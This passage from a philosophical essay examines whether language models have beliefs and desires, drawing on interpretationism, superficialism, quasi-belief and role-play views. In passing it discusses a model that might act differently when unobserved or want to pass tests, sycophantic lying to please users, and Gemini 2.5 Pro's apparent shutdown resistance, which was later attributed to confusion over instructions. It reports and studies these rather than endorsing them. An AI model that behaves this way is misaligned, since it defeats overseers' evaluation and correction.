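They draw a parallel with neuroscience. In 2017, Krakauer and colleagues criticised attempts to understand the brain mainly through its circuits. They doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would conclude that flight exists. They also discussed weakly electric fish, which locate objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's.

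Researchers mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They had to watch the fish catch prey to learn that signals this broad are mainly for communication, and that prey produce signals over a smaller area. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

The fish research gives a good reason to study behaviour before circuits, but not to avoid mental vocabulary. The researchers made progress by working out whether a signal meant communication or prey, which is closer to talking about goals than about neurons. They later found the mechanism too. Friedman and Duede accept that work on models' internals is worth pursuing, but they don't think it is the largest part of the explanation.

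A language model's setting is a conversation, and researchers can vary the model's training, standing instructions, prompt and tools, and how much earlier text it can use. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and a model with the ability would pass a test 95 per cent of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability to only about 66 per cent if a model without it would pass half the time, but to 99 per cent if a model without it would pass 1 per cent of the time.

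One example is a 2025 study by Geng and colleagues, who asked models about moral and political issues, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. They also tested whether the models would choose disposable or reusable utensils. The models then debated the issue, faced an attempt at persuasion or read about it. When the researchers repeated the questions, the models' stated views and choices had both shifted significantly. The study shows that a long conversation can change what an assistant says and does, and we can learn this without deciding whether the models believed anything.

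Sui, Duede and colleagues found that text in which a model has invented facts tends to read more like a story. An unusually story-like answer therefore deserves extra checking, though it may still be true.

Both examples help us decide when to trust a model, but they don't address what we owe models, where mental states seem most likely to matter. Friedman and Duede also admit that behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. This implies slow progress, which they regard as proper caution.

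But developers often need forecasts for settings they can't safely try. Even if a model has behaved well in a hundred kinds of test, they can't tell from the results alone what it will do when it thinks nobody is checking. They can derive a prediction from the hypothesis that it wants to pass tests. Researchers can test that prediction without deciding whether the model really wants anything, so this doesn't refute the behaviour-first proposal. It does suggest that people who adopt the proposal will keep using mental terms to come up with experiments.

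### Chatbots as role-players

Mental terms may also lead people to expect the wrong things. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that people see models as more human-like as the models get better at mimicking human language, and that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" add to this tendency. The argument holds only if these words lead people to expect human behaviour that models often don't show. If a colleague believes the office closes at six, you can expect them to plan around it tomorrow and to tell other people the same time. A model that tells you the office closes at six may tell someone else a different time.

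An alternative is to describe a chatbot as playing a role. If it writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may be writing what its character would plausibly write, which doesn't require any actual fear. Shanahan has also considered systems that play a distribution of characters at once. In a game of twenty questions, a person is supposed to settle on an object at the start, but a chatbot may claim to have done so when it hasn't. If you ask it to reveal the object, then rewind the conversation and ask again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers.

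People can still learn from a character. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats talk with chatbots as make-believe and connects this with how people learn from scientific instruments. You could pretend that a chatbot is telling you the capital of France and still learn what the capital is, as long as the system producing the words is reliable.

The role-play view leaves open what stays the same when the character changes. When Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin, its internal representation of their false beliefs changed little. We would say that a human actor's own beliefs had stayed the same. Whether we can say the same of a model depends on what it means to have a belief.

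### Minds as predictive patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a system will do. If you take the physical stance toward a chess program, you calculate what every electrical signal in the computer will do. If you take the design stance, you rely on what its designers built it to do. If you take the intentional stance, you assume that it wants to win and expect the move that would help it do so.

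Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, people have beliefs and desires but apples don't. They argue that when a model coins a new name and uses it to refer to something, this is easier to explain by beliefs and intentions than by details of the model's implementation. An interpretationist would take that as direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions.

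In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett connected this view with compression. A pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more efficiently than by a "bit map", which records everything piece by piece. For example, in the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules, and a five-cell shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. You can predict that it will move 100 cells in 400 steps if nothing is in the way, without updating each cell 400 times. This makes the glider a real pattern, even though it consists only of cells.

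Suppose a chatbot complies with about half of 1,000 requests and refuses the rest. Listing its decisions takes 1,000 bits. If the hypothesis that the chatbot wants to avoid helping people hurt others predicts 95 per cent of them, recording where the hypothesis fails takes about 286 bits. The hypothesis saves space if we can state it in fewer than 714 bits. But a list of forbidden topics might predict the decisions equally well and be shorter, so an interpretationist also has to compare the mental description with other descriptions.

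Keeling and Street (2026) make this comparison for a game of Dungeons & Dragons in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. Although the Queen has no mind, Callum can predict her next move from her desire to keep order at court, which is far easier than studying Roberta's neurons. We can predict the game equally well from the beliefs and desires of the two players, including their wish to keep the pretence going. This account assumes two minds instead of four, and it still works when Callum stops the game to complain that Roberta has acted out of character.

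Keeling and Street then ask whether a chatbot's character is like the Queen. If it were, something other than the character would need to have the mind. They reject one candidate, the language model behind the character, partly because several models, or several copies of one model, may contribute to a single conversation. They also cite early evidence that, outside the chat format, even models trained as assistants can produce output that makes no psychological sense.

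Another possibility is that the user is imagining the character's mind, as a castaway does with a volleyball called Wilson in the film *Cast Away*. But the volleyball does nothing unless something pushes it, and two castaways who didn't share their ideas about it would have no reason to make the same predictions. Two users who expect a chatbot to refuse a request can both find out whether they were right. Keeling and Street conclude that the character itself plausibly has a mind if interpretationism is true, but they don't try to establish interpretationism.

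The comparison with Wilson shows that chatbots behave predictably, but not that mental terms best describe their behavior. People can also test and agree on predictions about a thermostat. Keeling and Street mostly compare psychological explanations with descriptions of the hardware or the training objective, which are hard to use for prediction. Other non-mental descriptions are more useful. For example, knowing how GPT-5's software splits numbers into tokens helps predict which sums it will get wrong, while attributing beliefs or desires to it would not. The best description may therefore be mental for a model's refusals and mechanical for its arithmetic.

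Even for an interpretationist, predicting a model's behaviour and finding a mind in it are only partly the same task. They are the same when we predict the behaviour by attributing beliefs to the model. But we could also predict it perfectly by running an exact copy of the model, without attributing any beliefs to it.

### Belief as a matter of the surface

Schwitzgebel defends a related view, superficialism, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*. On this view, whether someone believes something depends entirely on relatively observable facts, not on the deep structure of their brain or program. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to tend to act and react in certain ways, whatever in the brain produces that tendency. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, refuse to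 wear them, think less of a friend's taste for buying them, and so on.

Part of the argument is about why we care what people believe. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, speak, act and feel exactly like people who find plaid dungarees hideous, but Jordan has a very unusual internal structure. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we would want another word for what the two have in common. We would use that word far more often than "belief", because it would cover what we need to know when choosing a birthday present for either of them.

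Superficialists disagree about what counts as the surface. If it includes only behaviour, Block's machine with its stored conversations could have beliefs, at least about things it only has to talk about. Schwitzgebel also includes conscious experience, such as revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. On his view, an entity that behaved like a believer but experienced nothing would be a borderline case of belief at best.

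Superficialists can have good reasons to look inside a model. The facts that matter to them include what the model would do in situations nobody has tried. This is hard to observe, and evidence about the model's mechanisms may be the best guide to it. A superficialist would treat that evidence the way a doctor treats a blood test for stamina, as a sign of what the person can do and not as part of what stamina is. Representationalists think having the right internal state is part of having a belief, so they could run the same experiments and interpret the results differently.

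### How stable the behaviour has to be

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see its outputs as different means to one goal. It would be similarly hard to attribute beliefs to a person whose opinions changed with every rewording of a question.

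They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent that plays chess with you wants to win, even if another agent produced by the same model was writing poetry yesterday. The other is that the varied behaviour serves a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. If so, contradictory answers may be evidence that the model is lying, not that it lacks beliefs.

If we treat each conversation as a separate agent, we can still attribute beliefs to it, but doing so is less useful. A safety tester who discovers what one agent wants may have learned little about the agents that users will meet. The idea also requires something to last throughout a conversation. Keeling and Street report Jonathan Birch's argument that chatbots create only an illusion of a lasting companion, because data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas might each process one step of the same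 conversation, with only the text passing between them.

Keeling and Street reply that the text can be enough to make a character's later state depend on its earlier one. For example, a character that a user tells off for being condescending may later apologise at length for a similar remark. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men take on in turn.

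The idea that models want to please users explains too much unless we specify in advance what a particular user would like, because almost any answer could please somebody. Researchers could do that by changing the user's stated opinion and leaving everything else the same. The results would support the idea if the model's answers followed the opinion on many topics and changed less when researchers reworded the question without affecting what the user wants.

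Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss whether models act at all, since many only produce text. They reply that a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires. One study had ChatGPT-3 play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The study found that the model tended to offer more if it had previously received offers.

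Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write and test code across many files, and change their approach when a plan fails. A natural explanation is that an agent believes a certain file contains the error and intends to fix it.

Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and Millière has argued that current training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two seem less serious, since employees also get many of their goals from other people and someone with severe amnesia can still believe things. The third matters more, because if an agent's conduct comes from a mix of competing tendencies, there may be no single set of desires to attribute to it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence inconclusive.

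Schwitzgebel offers a more practical standard, called belief\*, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has a belief\* about something if it gives the same answer whenever asked, relies on that answer when it is relevant to other questions, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. It must also keep doing these things unless it gets new evidence.

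In March 2025, the models Schwitzgebel tried generally failed this standard. ChatGPT 4.5 gave inconsistent answers about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first answered that the element two places to the right of manganese was iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. Newer models have since replaced both. Schwitzgebel still thought that language models were stable enough about well-known facts, such as the capital of France, that it was reasonable to speak of belief\*.

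This standard applies topic by topic and has no sharp cut-off. That fits the experiments on preferences, where models' choices had a clear direction but did not follow one exact ranking. How much stability we need depends on what we want to predict. If a model treats a file as belonging to a certain project 95 per cent of the time, we can predict its next step well by saying that it "believes" this. But over a task with 20 steps, it will treat the file that way throughout only about 36 per cent of the time, if the lapses are independent.

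### Quasi-beliefs

Researchers may want to discuss what a coding model takes to be true without first settling what belief is. For instance, whether it "thinks" it is writing for Linux or Windows affects which commands it will use. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term quasi-belief for this purpose. A system quasi-believes something if it behaves in a way that can be interpreted as believing it, and quasi-desires are defined the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself by this test, but Chalmers takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs.

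Most philosophers reject interpretationism, but much of the usefulness of mental terms doesn't depend on it. If a model quasi-desires to be helpful and quasi-believes that a certain answer would help most, we can expect it to give that answer whichever theory of belief is correct.

Chalmers accepts that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about the flat's layout. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a term this broad misses what makes language models interesting, since it would also apply to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s. Congdon adds that an instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's quasi-beliefs at once, and doubts that a psychological term is useful for something so dependent on context.

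Chalmers answers worries about instability by arguing that a core of consistent behaviour is enough, even if a model has no quasi-beliefs on topics where it is inconsistent. This seems right for many practical purposes. If a villain prompt reliably reverses a model's values, we can still predict both versions of the model. Systems as different as a vacuum cleaner and a coding agent can both have quasi-beliefs, but this low bar is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions from the word alone.

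The greater danger is that people will forget what the term leaves open. Someone who adopts "quasi-belief" to avoid a dispute may come to use it to mean that models have no real beliefs, a claim that would need an argument. People may also drop the prefix, as Schwitzgebel expects them to drop the asterisk in belief\*. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, and someone has since moved them, people will say it believes they are there. He thinks doubts about whether it "really" believes this may come to seem like a philosopher's quibble.

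### The case that models have beliefs

According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a much bolder view, that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. The argument assumes that doing these things takes a mind and that models really do them. A critic can reject the second assumption and say that a model only produces text that people can use as an answer. Someone who finds it obvious that ChatGPT answers questions will see this reply as special pleading, but the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts its assumptions.

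Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, start instead with theories of belief, surveying ones that demand more and more of a believer's internal structure. They conclude that under almost all of these theories, language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs and desires. The conclusion doesn't depend on a single theory, but it is only as strong as the evidence that agents meet each theory's conditions.

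Like Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever think that looking inside a model has limits. They imagine a module that constrains how the brain behaves but isn't directly part of its neural circuits. Studying which neurons fire would never reveal this module, but we couldn't explain the brain without it. They conclude that research on a model's mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Someone can therefore reject looking for a mind inside the network and still think that models have minds.

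In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) respond to two common arguments against attributing mental states to models. One appeals to brittle behaviour: if small changes to a task make a model fail, critics conclude that it lacks the ability. Similarly, a teacher will suspect cheating or memorisation if a student does well on that teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's.

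Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as three tokens rather than as separate letters, so the problem is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make predictable mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Models have made similar mistakes with an old riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, giving that answer even in versions where the mother had died.

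This weakens arguments from isolated failures, but a defender could also use it to excuse every failure. Each excuse should therefore come with a testable prediction. If a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because the word is split into tokens, it should count better when spaces separate the letters. If it doesn't, the critic has a stronger case. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability.

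The other argument appeals to how models are trained and how they work. On one version, we don't need beliefs to explain a model's output because it is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that two explanations can both be true. A description of your nerve cells can explain why you reached for a glass without showing that you weren't thirsty. Next-token prediction is also too general an explanation to rule out reasoning. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model might use logic or a memorised phrase. Either would count as predicting the next token, but only the logic would help it with unfamiliar arguments.

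Another version of the argument is that a model's history rules out understanding altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't express an intention to communicate because the model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues respond that training on human text and human ratings might well teach a model to represent what people think. It is also unclear which kinds of history a model would need in order to understand.

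They make an exception for consciousness. Training on people's descriptions of their experiences could fully explain why a model says it feels pain, even if it feels none. They therefore defend only the view that models can have beliefs and desires in an undemanding sense, such as having an internal state with the right content and causal role. Consciousness and moral agency plausibly require more.

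One worry is that their conclusion is trivial, since models of course have beliefs if we define belief undemandingly enough. They reply that a good undemanding definition picks out a real kind of mental state, even if human belief involves more. But a supporter of quasi-beliefs could accept every fact they cite and still decline to call the state mental. It is hard to see what further experiment would decide between the two views.

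### What mental terms add

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that mental explanations predict more than rival explanations. For example, saying that a model can work out what people believe implies that it will pass new tests of this ability, whereas a model that multiplies matrices could output anything.

They make this case with examples, but researchers could test it by experiment. One group of forecasters would describe a model only in terms of beliefs and desires, another in terms of abilities or mechanisms, and a third by listing its past behaviour. Each group would then predict the model's behaviour in new settings, and researchers would compare their log scores. The results would probably differ by task. Descriptions in terms of beliefs and desires should help most when an agent can reach the same end in many ways, and least with arithmetic errors such as a misplaced carry.

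Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent resistance to shutdown shows how mental terms can both mislead and help. Describing it as "self-preservation" relied on an expectation from human and animal life that was wrong. But the explanation that replaced it, confusion about which instruction took priority, is also a mental description. The researchers would have been worse off if they had formed no hypothesis about the model's aims, or if they had accepted the first one as fact.

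Mental terms may also have a use besides prediction. Some philosophers think that we attribute beliefs to people partly to shape how they act. If you tell a child that she cares about fairness, you invite her to act fairly and give others a standard to hold her to. Friedman and Duede are open to treating models this way if it encourages good behaviour, but we would have to study the models' behaviour to find out whether it does.

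### Moral status and responsibility

Attributing desires to a model may help us predict its behaviour, but that can't settle what we owe it. We can predict a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to cover the floor, but few people think we wrong it by switching it off. Goldstein and Levinstein note that on one important account, harm depends on whether desires are satisfied, and that full consciousness may also be necessary. On such an account, we need to know whether a model has real desires, and perhaps whether it feels anything. A record of its behaviour could be evidence about this, but the term "quasi-desire" is defined to apply whether or not the model has real desires or feelings.

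Other moral claims depend on other attitudes. Almotahari (2025) argues that people who converse cooperatively respect one another, because each cares about getting things right for the other, and that we ought to respect those who respect us. Almotahari holds that we don't owe language models this respect, and infers that they aren't cooperative conversation partners. Someone who thought that models did care about getting things right for us could conclude from the same principles that we owe them respect.

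Schwitzgebel expects disagreement about whether AI systems are conscious to last a long time, because every test relies on assumptions that some experts reasonably reject. A policy on how to treat models may have to allow for that uncertainty.

Assigning responsibility is often easier without considering a model's mental states. If a lender's model unfairly rejects someone, a court can require the lender to explain and correct the decision without asking what the model intended. To blame the model itself, we would need to know what it intended and understood, because we usually blame people less for accidents than for deliberate harm and excuse those who couldn't have understood what they were doing. Calling a model's output a "lie", in the full sense of the word, would imply that the model believed something else and meant to mislead. An engineer can try to prevent the false statement without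 making either claim.

### Disagreements about facts and about words

Several of these disputes are empirical. Experiments can test how much a model's answers change when irrelevant wording changes, whether its apparent goals carry over to new tasks, whether mental descriptions predict its behavior better than other descriptions, and whether a failure disappears when researchers remove its supposed cause. Researchers could also test part of Shanahan's worry about the word "believes" by checking whether people who read a description that uses it make worse predictions than people who read a plainer one.

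Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed about all of that. Suppose an interpretationist, a representationalist and a supporter of quasi-beliefs know that a model treats Paris as the capital of France in 99 per cent of conversations, and agree on which internal states cause this. They might still disagree about whether the model believes that Paris is the capital. If they expect the same behaviour and think we should treat the model in the same way, they are mostly disagreeing about how to use the word "believes". Goldstein and Levinstein mention that models may differ so much from existing minds that there is no definite fact about how the word applies. We would then have to choose a meaning, and it would be sensible to choose a useful one.

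Disagreement about consciousness is different from disagreement about belief. Two people could agree about everything a model does and every number it computes, and one could still think it suffers while the other thinks it feels nothing. On most views, at least one of them would be wrong about the model, not just about how to use a word, and redefining "belief" wouldn't tell us which.
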